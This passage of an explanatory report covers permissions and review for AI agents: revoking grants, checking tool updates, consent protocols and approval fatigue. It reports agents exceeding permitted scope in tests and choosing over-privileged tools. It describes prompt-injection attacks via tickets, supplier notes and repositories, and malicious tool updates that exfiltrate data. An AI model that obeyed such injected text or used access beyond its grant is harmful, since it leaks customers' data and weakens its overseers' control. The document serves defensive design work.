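| Use passwords pasted into tickets | From every ticket | From the open ticket |

Three of the eight effects are gone and the other five are narrower. To stop the refunds, the shop had to remove the payment permission and record approvals somewhere the ticket agent can't write. With only the first change, the ticket agent could still have posted "approved by staff" and let the refund workflow pay.

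The remaining damage depends on the attack. A customer who plants an instruction in a ticket gets only his own record, which he could have requested anyway. A tampered software library is worse, because it can read each ticket as it arrives. Over a day it could collect up to 300 customers' records, compared with 40,000 before, and post them as a reply to a ticket that the attacker opened. The shop could make this harder by handling each ticket in a fresh process that keeps nothing from the last one.

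The shop needs to test whether its systems enforce the permissions in the table. Jarmak suggests checking both that forbidden actions fail and that permitted ones work, so the shop should try to issue a refund with the ticket workflow's identity, confirm that the payment service refuses, and then confirm that ordinary replies still work. It should repeat these tests whenever a role, scope or tool changes.

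### Permissions that end with a subtask

A workflow may keep a permission for the whole task when it needs it for only five minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a prototype that revokes such permissions. It sits between a coding agent and its tools and checks every call against a contract, a file that someone writes before the task begins.

In the paper's running example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program's API file and carry the change over to its serialization file.

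1. **Initial permissions.** The agent can work on the API file and its test, and can run that test. It has no access to the serialization file.
2. **Request.** The agent asks for the serialization file, which the contract lists as available on request. If it tries to read the project's packaging notes, PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them.
3. **Grant.** PORTICO issues handles, which are temporary references that each work for one file and one kind of action. The agent can read or edit the serialization file only through a handle, so knowing the file's name is not enough.
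4. **Closure.** When the tests pass, PORTICO ends the grant and removes the handles from the agent's options. It relies on a test that it launched itself and ignores any statement from the agent that the work is finished.
5. **Rejection of stale handles.** If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before the action takes effect. The agent needs a new grant, which its own text alone cannot trigger.

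To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same initial permissions and the same grants at the same moments, but never took the grants back. Both completed all ten test runs without leaving the permitted scope. When the agent then tried to reread a file after the grant for that file should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed them. The result was the same in six further cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle.

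A system without revocation will allow reuse, so the ten-to-ten result mainly confirms that PORTICO works as designed. The more useful finding is that closure didn't prevent agents from completing any tasks in those runs. The experiment doesn't show how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work.

A broader test placed forbidden but tempting resources within the agent's reach in 17 scenarios, each run five times. The agent broke the contract in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with a fixed list of allowed tools and paths, and in none under PORTICO. However, PORTICO's rules and the scoring came from the same contract, so the result shows that PORTICO enforced the contract as written. If a contract grants access to a file by mistake, PORTICO will allow that access too.

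Most of the tests were small, artificial coding tasks limited to ten steps or fewer, and the main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, which is well behind the best models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed all three extra tasks it attempted under PORTICO. The guarantees hold only if every tool call passes through PORTICO, and closing a grant does not erase what the agent has already read. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write, which could decide whether anyone uses such a system.

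### What six national agencies ask for

The joint guidance of May 2026 comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, two American agencies (CISA and the NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes a scenario in which an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the agent's owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output.

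An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges, including permission to change contracts and approve payments. Because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent, the logs look normal and the attack takes longer to detect.

Another scenario in the guidance closely resembles the online shop. A company's support agent triages tickets and uses a third-party scheduling component with broad access. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions instead of having each request checked. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

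The agencies' recommendations cover most of the mechanisms above. Each agent should have its own identity with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a register of agents and keys and refuse any that aren't on it. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and any extra rights granted for a subtask should end with it. High-impact actions should require a credential issued for that action, and a central service should check permission for each request. The agencies also want organisations to separate high-risk agents from the rest, keep agents from writing to the logs, and prohibit them from changing their own privileges.

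The guidance offers no measurements, and its scenarios are invented. It also doesn't rank its many recommendations, which would help a small company that can follow only a few. Some recommendations require more than current tools support. For instance, an MCP server that accepts only a static key can't demand fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The agencies seem aware of the gap, since they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now. That advice, read strictly, would rule out the shop's refund workflow.

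### Do narrow permissions make agents fail?

Developers grant broad access partly out of carelessness and partly because they can't predict what an agent will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub token, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can access. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

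The evidence from deployments is thin but supports the worry. Jarmak summarises one organisation's account of using agents internally for a year. The organisation reported that agents made decisions on incomplete information when their permissions were too narrow, and that small mistakes had large consequences when permissions were too broad. The account is self-reported and gives no failure rates.

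PORTICO tested agents on 37 coding tasks, most of which needed some access beyond the narrow initial permissions. Agents succeeded in 21% of runs when restricted to those permissions, 97% with a fixed but broader list of allowed tools and paths, and 87% when they could request more access as they worked. Agents that could request access never left the permitted scope, whereas agents with the fixed list did in about 8% of runs.

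Closing grants reduced task completion more in a separate check on real software projects, where agents completed 31 of 42 tasks when grants closed and all 42 when they stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended a grant too early or gave no way to renew it, and to models that didn't request a new one. Better contracts could fix some of these failures but would take more effort to write.

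So the objection holds for permissions that are narrow and fixed, but is weaker for permissions that start narrow and can be expanded. Much existing access also goes unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities across its customers' cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, which suggests that many organisations could remove a good deal of access before affecting any agent's work. But an agent's needs vary more than a conventional program's, so a month of disuse is weaker evidence that a permission can be removed.

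Jarmak proposes treating reading and writing separately. An agent investigating a failed software release can have standing access to the logs, settings and health checks, so that it has the full context. If it proposes restoring the previous version, it gets permission for only that operation on that service. This works well where reading is harmless, but the shop's customer records could leak, because anything an agent can read may end up in its output.

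Requests for more access create work for the people who approve them, and those people tend to say yes. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a budget instead. The agent would start with a few permissions and could borrow more within limits set by its owner, at a price that rises with the power of the permission and with repeated requests. It would see each price and could choose a cheaper option. Nobody has tested this yet, and a model has no inherent reason to save its budget. The paper cites a study in which 6 of 11 AI agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough.

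### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Most of these controls check one action against one permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how that can fail. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and send it to the auditor. Every step passes because the agent is allowed to read invoices, create files and email the auditor, but the auditor now has data that the user wanted to withhold.

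To catch this, a system has to track where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor in which each new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. Before the agent sends report.csv, the monitor can trace the file to raw invoice rows and check this against the user's instruction. It classifies the action as allowed, violation or unknown, and blocks it in the last two cases.

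The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a benchmark. When it could block actions, the share of attacks that had an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. A proper summary is also derived from the raw rows, so the monitor has the difficult task of distinguishing adding up the rows from copying them. Its ability to do so depends on how accurately it represents what each tool does.

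Limits on quantity can fail in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and hands the job to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user gets two items. If the shop caps each refund at £50 but sets no daily total, an attacker can request a hundred refunds. The remedy is to keep a shared record of what remains and require each agent to reserve its share before it acts. Checking the balance and reserving from it must happen in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last item.

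Surapani and colleagues name these combined limits as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. A simpler, cruder option is to forbid dangerous combinations altogether. Parkinson and colleagues adopt the Agents Rule of Two, under which no session may combine all three of untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. In their design, a session that has read sensitive data stays labeled as having done so after the permission ends, because the data is still in the agent's context.

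The rule would have blocked the GitHub attack they describe, in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. It would also ban the shop's ticket workflow, which reads strangers' messages, looks up personal data and sends replies. But after separation, the customer whose data the agent looks up also wrote the ticket and will receive the reply. The rule's three broad labels don't capture this, so the shop would have to make an exception and rely on the database to enforce the customer number.

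## Which changes to an agent should trigger a fresh review?

The changes that the online shop failed to review were easy to notice, because a developer had to edit the shared credential's permissions each time. Many other changes don't alter the permissions, such as when a supplier adds an input to a tool, a company switches to a new model, or strangers gain a way to write text that an agent reads.

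Some tool suppliers publish new versions every few days, so a company that reviewed every change would probably soon approve changes without reading them. To decide which changes matter, it helps to ask whether the agent's recorded permissions or tool descriptions now allow something they previously didn't. Other changes affect only how the agent may use the authority it already has.

### Four groups of change

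Changes can occur in the permissions, in the tools, in the agent itself, or in the people and data around it.

| Group | Change | Example at the shop | Wider on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | New scope, resource or duration | The ticket agent may issue refunds, or its token lasts a month | Yes |
| Tools | Tool added | The ticket agent gets a tool that sends email | Yes |
| Tools | Inputs widened | The lookup tool accepts a new argument | Yes, but only in the description of its inputs |
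| Tools | Server or code replaced | The lookup tool's supplier moves it to another server | No |
| Agent | New model, instructions or memory | The refund agent switches to a cheaper model | No |
| Agent | Right to create sub-agents | The report agent may hand work to helpers | Yes |
| People | New owner or users | The refund agent's owner leaves the company | Usually not |
| Data | Newly untrusted input | Customers' comments appear among the sales figures | No |

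A program can catch most of the changes marked "yes" by comparing the old record with the new one. Someone who knows what the agent does has to catch the others. When customers' comments are added to the sales figures, the report workflow keeps the same permissions, but strangers can now write text that reaches an agent that can send email. A new model may resist a malicious ticket better or worse than the old one, and checking its permissions won't show which. If the refund agent's owner leaves, there may be nobody to notice when the agent no longer needs its access.

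New users are a borderline case. An agent limited to its users' access can do more once an administrator starts using it, even though nobody has edited the agent's permissions.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add two changes that such a list can easily miss. A coding agent that moves from testing its work to publishing it keeps the same model and tools, but its next mistake may reach customers. Changes to the safeguards around an agent, such as its sandbox, logs or approval steps, can also make its access unsafe if that access was safe only because of them. Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent's ordinary authority should never allow it to change these safeguards.

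They also distinguish between text that an agent uses once and text that it stores. A web page that informs a single answer may need no review. But if the agent saves advice from the page as a rule for future tasks, the page's author can influence those tasks too.

### When an old approval no longer applies

An approval is for a particular agent in particular conditions, so a change can make it out of date even if it doesn't expand the agent's formal permissions. Zhang and Zhang therefore separate whether a grant remains valid after a change from how much authority the agent has if it does.

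In their model, a grant fixes a ceiling B, which is the set of effects the agent may ever cause under that grant. It also lists the kinds of change that it can survive. If any other kind of change occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent has asked for nothing new. If the grant survives, the permissions active at time t are

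Pₜ = Proposedₜ ∩ B

where Proposedₜ is whatever the system suggests allowing at that moment. A good record can be a reason to activate more of B, but it can't raise B, since the agent helps to produce its own record. Only a new decision by the user can do that.

Someone still has to list the changes that don't require a fresh review. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers a way to derive that list by recording the evidence behind each approval and the conditions under which the evidence holds. Suppose a company lets an agent trade on its own after testing it in calm markets. If prices become much more volatile, the test results no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the agent's model, tools or credentials. The agent might then be limited to making recommendations. The company's account balance may also change every minute,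 but those changes need no review unless the approval depended on the balance.

The same reasoning applies to agents that rewrite their own instructions or learn new skills. A test of version 17 is weak evidence about version 18 if the agent has since altered the part that was tested. Shajari doesn't conclude that every such change should end the agent's access. Some tests cover a whole class of changes, and a company can keep the permissions whose evidence still applies and suspend the rest.

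When the shop approves the lookup tool, it could simply write down the assumptions behind the approval, such as that the tool returns data only to the agent that called it and that staff control the server the tool runs on. If either stops being true, the approval needs a new review.

The evidence for both proposals is limited. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model without measurements, and Shajari tested a prototype only on simulated trading. Shajari's method also misses any dependency that nobody recorded.

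### How an update that breaks nothing can widen authority

Tool updates are better studied, and a program can make much of the decision about whether one should trigger a fresh review. Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other input. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` input, which can be any text and selects the program that interprets the command.

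A user may have approved the tool with a rule about which commands it could run, written for one interpreter. Once an update lets the agent choose the interpreter, that rule no longer determines what will happen on the computer. Developers would still call the update backward compatible, because every call that worked before still works.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, November 2026) proposes a test for such updates. It calls an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what a tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs code. `shell` and the address of a server that will receive the results are authority-bearing, but a page number or a search filter is not. An approval remains valid after an update only if, for every authority-bearing argument, the new version rejects every value that the old version rejected.

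The test works on the tool's input schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts. Let S be the old schema, S′ the new one, and K the authority-bearing arguments. π_K[S] stands for all the combinations of values that those arguments can take in calls that S accepts. The approval survives if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

An omitted argument counts as having its declared default. If it has no default, it takes the special value ⊥, which means the server decides. Under version 0.1.34, a caller could only leave `shell` out, so its set of possible values was {⊥}. Under version 0.1.35, the set also contains every string. Because the new set includes values the old one didn't, the tool needs a fresh approval.

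Backward compatibility requires the new version to accept every call the old one did, or [S] ⊆ [S′], where [S] is the set of calls that S accepts. The authority test instead requires the new version to accept no additional calls, which is why harmless-looking updates so often fail it. Conversely, if a supplier makes an optional argument compulsory, some old calls will fail, but the agent gains no authority.

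The definition covers combinations because arguments can depend on each other. A tool might require either a file's identifier or its full path. If an update drops that requirement, each argument still accepts the same values, but a caller can now omit both and let the server choose the file.

Ameur and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and the server and applies the test whenever a tool's definition changes. It also suspends a tool if the server's identity changes, or if the server stops describing the tool as read-only. The program hides a suspended tool from the model until a person approves the new version, adds a restriction or refuses. It also asks a person when it can't determine whether an update widens anything.

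By default, the test treats every argument as authority-bearing. A person can mark some as harmless to reduce the number of questions, but the server can't, so a malicious supplier gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name. A supplier also can't get around the test with a series of small updates, because if each update stays within the version before it, the last one stays within the version the user approved. Ameur and colleagues checked this reasoning with a proof assistant.

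The program that makes the comparison is less certain than the proof. In a test on 600 artificial updates, 330 of which widened authority, an earlier version accepted 27 of the 330 without flagging them. The corrected version caught all 330, and all 333 updates that widened authority in a second set. It also flagged 123 of the 270 updates that widened nothing, though real suppliers make a different mix of changes.

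### What 604 releases showed

Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, dating from January 2025 to September 2026, and compared each release with the next in the sample. They found 1,197 changes to the input schemas of existing tools. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one input.

Many of those 412 were probably harmless, because the count treats any extra argument as a widening, even a page number. Two of the researchers labelled a selection of arguments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They concluded that at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an argument that carried authority. For example, a web-scraping server gained an argument for the address to send results to, and a GitLab server gained one for choosing the target project.

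An organisation could use any of four rules to decide when to ask for fresh approval. The comparison below covers only tools that existed in both releases, because all four rules require approval for the 907 tools that suppliers added.

| Ask again when | Re-approvals | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
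| The new schema may admit something the old one refused (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |
| The update is incompatible | 617 | 412 |

The last two totals are close by coincidence. The SchemaCaps rule produces 645 questions, including one for each of the 412 compatible widenings, none of which trigger a question under the compatibility rule. The two rules can therefore both flag at most 233 changes. At least 384 of the compatibility rule's 617 questions are about updates that SchemaCaps allows without review, mostly because they only narrow what the tool accepts. A company that switched from the compatibility rule to SchemaCaps would do about 5% more reviews, most of them for updates that the old rule would not have flagged.

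Even 645 questions is a lot, at about 17 per server over 21 months. The researchers took no more than 20 releases of any server, so a company that installed every release could face more. Nearly all of the questions come from outside suppliers' servers, and only 40 come from the official reference servers.

Guessing from an argument's name whether it carries authority would cut the total to 413, but this method makes many errors. A quarter of the arguments it flagged carried no authority, and it missed at least two in five of those that did, including one called `saveScript`. A better way to save effort is probably to have someone mark harmless arguments once for each tool a company relies on.

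The counts show that such updates exist, but they are weak evidence of how common the updates are. The sample favoured popular servers that run on the user's own machine, and two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that the name-based method flagged. The researchers settled some details of their classification after seeing the data, and did the labelling themselves. They didn't ask any users which of the 645 questions seemed worth answering.

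### What current software does

Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that connect agents to MCP servers or scan those servers for problems. For some, they set up a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. The tool kept its name and description, but it was no longer restricted to a safe folder and had a new address to send data to.

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for a new approval because a tool's inputs had widened. The official MCP development kits for Python and TypeScript sent the widened call. VS Code, a programming editor, ties approvals to the tool's name, so they remain valid after the change. Vercel's development kit has an optional check that reports any change but doesn't indicate whether authority has grown. A security scanner, mcp-scan, compared only the description and gave no warning. The documentation for Claude Desktop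 and Cursor didn't make their behaviour clear.

Often there is no approval to renew. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Neither Side Confirms* that 32 of 41 popular open-source agent applications and development kits had no approval step by default.

### The same inputs, but different behaviour

The most serious limit of SchemaCaps is that a server can change what it does without changing its input schema. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways in which a trusted server can turn malicious after approval, including a new backdoor behind the same interface, a tampered dependency, and an address that now leads to the attacker's machine. SchemaCaps would detect none of these if the server's name and launch command stayed the same. A supplier could also combine a malicious change with a slightly narrower schema. SchemaCaps would accept this silently,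 but a rule that flags any change would catch it.

Honest suppliers also change what a tool does without changing its schema. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared releases of DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases. Version 0.22.2 let a call alter a database meant to be read-only, and version 0.22.6 blocked the same call. A reference server for the version-control system Git had a similar flaw and a similar fix. In both cases the newer release was safer. Teams should therefore review rollbacks as well as updates, because going back to an older release after a fault may undo a security fix.

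The timing of a change also matters, because a tool's version may change after an agent prepares a call but before the call runs, for instance while a person takes ten minutes to approve it. A request to create a repository that gives only a name produces a private repository with version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server, but a public one with version 1.3. Kim and Kang held back 12 calls by GPT-5.6 Sol to an artificial tool while they updated it, and all 12 then had the new version's effect. Their remedy ties each pending call to the tool version it was prepared for, and allows another version to replace it only if an analysis of the replacement's code shows that the call will still do what the user approved. In a test with six pending calls, the system completed the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would have created public ones.

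Keeping a tool at a fixed version is a common defence, but its behaviour can still change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks, with every server held at one version. Seven tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools with new content, and three others changed because a reinstallation had brought in a newer version of a software library. There was no sign of malice. ProbeID stores a tool's responses at the time of approval and compares them with later ones. In a trial with maliciously altered tools, it reduced the number of agent tasks that received wrong data from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose stored requests didn't trigger the altered behaviour. ProbeID would also miss a tool that answers correctly but copies the data elsewhere.

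### Signed tool definitions

SchemaCaps relies on the server to send an honest definition. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose as an extension to MCP, lets the user's software check where a definition came from. The supplier signs each one with a private key. The definition includes the tool's description, inputs, version number and required permissions. The user's software then handles it as follows:

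1. It checks the signature against the supplier's public key, and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks the user to approve the new version.
3. If the version number is the same, it compares a hash of the definition, which is a short code computed from its content, with the hash it stored at approval. A mismatch means that someone has changed the definition without announcing a new version, and the software asks again.
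4. If the version number is lower, the organisation's policy decides whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.

This prevents an outsider from passing off a copy as the supplier's tool, which SchemaCaps isn't designed to do. But ETDI doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Correcting a spelling mistake in the description triggers a review, just as adding a `shell` argument does. Its review load would therefore be closest to the 2,004 in the comparison above.

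A signature also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose supplier later makes it search the user's documents for financial information, while still calling it version 1.0. The supplier could do this without changing the signed definition. The definition can include a hash of the technical contract for the service behind the tool, so that a change to the contract forces a new version, but the malicious code might not need a different contract. Bhatt and colleagues also propose checking each of a tool's actions against a policy, which could stop the wallpaper tool from opening the documents whatever its definition contains.

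### Consent that lapses when the agent changes

SchemaCaps and ETDI deal only with tools. Anumati, a protocol for agents that call other agents, also covers changes in the caller. Before an agent may use another company's agent, it has to record how it understands each clause of that company's terms, such as a ban on combining data from several customers. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, defines three events that require renewed consent:

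- **New terms.** The called agent's owner publishes a new policy. The calling agent fetches it, identifies the clauses that have changed and decides again.
- **A changed agent.** The calling agent has a fingerprint, which is a hash of its model's name, its list of tools and settings such as its main instructions. If the fingerprint changes, the agent has to reconsider every clause, because a different model may read the same words differently.
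- **A new principal.** The agent starts to act for a different person, and has to give consent from the beginning in that person's name.

The company that owns the called agent can choose whether consent lapses when the terms change, when the calling agent changes, or in either case. A financial service might want consent to lapse in either case, while a low-risk service might accept any caller that has agreed to the current terms.

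Kadaboina exhaustively checked a small model of the protocol and found no case in which a call went ahead after the fingerprint had changed but before the agent renewed its consent. In real use, though, the calling agent reports its own fingerprint and the other side can't verify it, so a dishonest agent could keep sending the old one.

A trivial edit to the instructions also has the same effect on the fingerprint as a new model, and Kadaboina leaves open how to tell which changes are material. The list of what the fingerprint covers omits the stored contents of an agent's memory, so an agent that had saved a malicious rule from a ticket would keep its fingerprint and its consent. Because the agent renews the consent itself, a person may never see a change unless the company adds its own review.

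### A new export address for the lookup tool

Suppose the supplier of the shop's customer-lookup tool releases a new version with an optional argument called `export_to`. If the caller enters an address there, the tool returns the customer's record and also sends it to that address. Existing calls work as before, and the lookup agent's permissions look the same because it still has read-only access to the customer database.

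The update nevertheless reopens a way for customer data to get out, which the shop had closed by limiting the ticket workflow's network connections. Malicious code in that workflow can now have the lookup tool send each record to an outside server, provided the tool's own machine can reach the internet. The restriction to one customer per ticket still limits which record can be sent, but it doesn't restrict the destination.

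| Test | Result for the new version |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | No review, because every old call still works |
| SchemaCaps | Review, because callers previously had to leave `export_to` out |
| ETDI | Review, because the definition has changed |
| Anumati | Renewed consent if the agent's fingerprint covers its tools' inputs, but only to the terms of the agents it calls |
| The shop's written assumptions | Review, because the tool no longer returns data only to its caller |

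The SchemaCaps result depends on whether the old version's input schema rejected arguments it didn't mention. By default, a schema accepts them. If the old lookup tool had such an open schema, a caller could already have sent `export_to`, and the tool would presumably have ignored it. Under the definition, the new version then accepts nothing that the old one refused, so the approval carries over automatically. The shop should insist on a closed schema when it first approves a tool, or treat an open one as permission for any argument the supplier may add later.

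If the shop wants the new version but doesn't need exports, it can approve the update on the condition that `export_to` stays empty. The program in front of the server then refuses any call that fills in that argument but still allows ordinary lookups. If a later version gives the argument a default address, SchemaCaps will suspend the tool again. If the supplier changes the server to copy records to the supplier's own address, the schema won't change, and the shop's best protection is to run the tool on a machine that can't connect to the internet.

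## What does a fresh review look like in practice, and does it work?

Large platforms already have procedures for apps that request more access, and GitHub, Google and Microsoft publish theirs for developers and administrators. *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification released in July, sets out the rules for agents that need more access in the middle of a task.

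### How platforms handle a request for more access

| | Who approves | What they see | Does the old access continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Apps | The owner of each account that installed the app, or each user for personal account permissions | The new permissions, and a note if the developer wrote one | Yes |
| Google | Google's reviewers, then the user | Reviewers see a written justification and a demonstration video | Apparently, if the app doesn't use the new scopes early |
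| Microsoft Entra | An administrator | The permissions, details of the app, who asked and why | Microsoft's instructions don't specify |
| MCP | The authorization server, which may or may not ask the user | Depends on the authorization server | Yes, and the agent asks to keep it |

A GitHub App is a program that works on code repositories with its own set of permissions. If its developer adds a permission, the change doesn't take effect on an account until the owner approves it. If the owner ignores the request, the app keeps its existing permissions, though GitHub warns that it may not work as expected. Removing a permission takes effect immediately. GitHub's help pages disagree about whether users are notified of changes to personal account permissions. GitHub emails every user who has to approve such a change, according to the page for developers, but the page for approvers states that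 it sends no notice if those are the only permissions requested, and the app has to prompt the user itself.

Google checks developers before users decide whether to grant access. Under Google's *Sensitive scope verification*, a developer who wants a sensitive scope, such as reading calendar events, must explain what the app will do with it and why a narrower scope would not be enough. The developer must also record a video of a user granting the access and the app using it. The check can take up to ten days. An app that uses the new scope before then may still work, but Google shows its users a warning and caps their number at 100. Apps used only by an organisation's own staff are exempt, so many in-house agents skip this check.

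In Microsoft Entra, an employee who isn't allowed to approve an app can send the request to an administrator, who can approve, deny or block it. Blocking also prevents future requests for the same app. Microsoft advises refusing an app whose requested permissions seem to exceed what its features need, such as a site-management tool that would be able to read every mailbox. Approving one employee's request opens the app to everyone in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it. Microsoft says the audit log entry for an approval doesn't identify the approver or the app, and denials appear under the same activity name as approvals, "Approve all requests in business flow".

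MCP's procedure is the only one of the four designed for agents. When an agent's token lacks a scope that a call requires, the server refuses the call and lists the missing scopes. The agent's software then asks the authorization server for a token that covers both those scopes and the ones it had already requested, and retries the call a few times at most. The authorization server involves the user only "if necessary", so an agent's access can grow without a person seeing the request.

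*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) links the growing set of scopes to long agent tasks, which may need extra privileges as new information turns up. Adding scopes this way is convenient, but the procedure doesn't remove a scope when the step that needed it is over. The PORTICO prototype addresses this leftover access by ending a permission when its subtask ends. Software may also lag behind the specification. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reported having to log out completely and start again to approve one more scope.

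All four procedures respond to a change in scope. When the supplier adds the `export_to` argument to the shop's lookup tool, the tool's scope stays read-only, so none of the four would trigger a review and the shop needs its own procedure.

### Reviewing the export address

A reviewer can't tell what has changed without a record of the last approval. The register of agents that the joint guidance recommends can serve as one if each entry also has an owner, the agent's current access, the versions of its tools, the assumptions behind the approval and an expiry date. Suppose the shop has such an entry for its lookup agent, and the developer who maintains the agent is the owner. The review could go as follows:

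1. The program in front of the tool server suspends the new version. The shop keeps the old version running, so customers still get replies.
2. The developer sets out the old and new access side by side. The only difference is that the new version can send a customer's record to any address its machine can reach.
3. The developer explains why the shop needs the update. It corrects a fault in order dates, and the shop has no use for exports, so the request is for the new version with `export_to` kept empty.
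4. On a test system with invented customers, the developer checks that a call with an export address fails and an ordinary lookup succeeds. The tool's machine should open no outside connections during either.
5. The manager responsible for customer data reads the comparison and the test results, then approves the request, narrows it or refuses.
6. The new version handles 15 of the shop's 300 daily tickets for a week, and the old version handles the rest.
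7. The approval expires after six months, or sooner if the tool changes again. To renew it, the developer has to show that the agent still needs the access.

The manager, not the developer, approves the update, because the developer wants the date fault fixed and so has a reason to find the update safe. The shop could also hire an outside reviewer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement, in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

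The trial in the sixth step will catch common faults and miss rare ones. It covers 105 tickets. If a fault affects one ticket in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 65%

For a fault that affects one ticket in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. A malicious tool set to activate on a particular date could work normally all week.

OpenAI uses a similar sequence for whole models, reviewing each one before it moves from research to staff use and again before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for each stage. Research takes place in a sandbox, staff use comes with alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release adds protection against misuse at scale.

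OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staged access exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed. The failures appeared during limited staff use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control, then restored limited access. OpenAI is describing its own product, but it is also admitting that its first review was inadequate.

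Expiry dates address a different problem, access that nobody needs any more. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires a yearly independent security assessment for apps that can reach the most tightly controlled user data through a server. Google says that adding a scope between assessments doesn't require a new assessment, so an app may have access that its last assessment didn't cover. Entra's expiry setting applies only to unanswered requests, so it doesn't make approvals expire. If the developer is on holiday when the shop's approval expires, the ticket workflow stops, so the shop needs reminders and a deputy.

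Slow reviews can also be dangerous. When an update closes a security hole, the shop stays exposed until the manager approves it.

### Do people notice a dangerous request?

The shop's manager reads a page of evidence every so often, but most people who approve agents' requests see a short prompt many times a day and nearly always agree to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. About 62% of users have either told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

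Approving 97% of prompts could be reasonable if nearly all are harmless. To find out whether users notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

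Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because they get so many.

The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own systems, they would still approve more than half of them.

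People do push back on other kinds of request. When the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with security, because users reviewing a plan are checking whether the agent has understood the job. Still, the rejections show that users will read something that seems worth reading. Nobody appears to have measured how many bad changes an approver catches when given a comparison of old and new access, as the shop's manager was.

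### ConLeash: fewer questions, narrower answers

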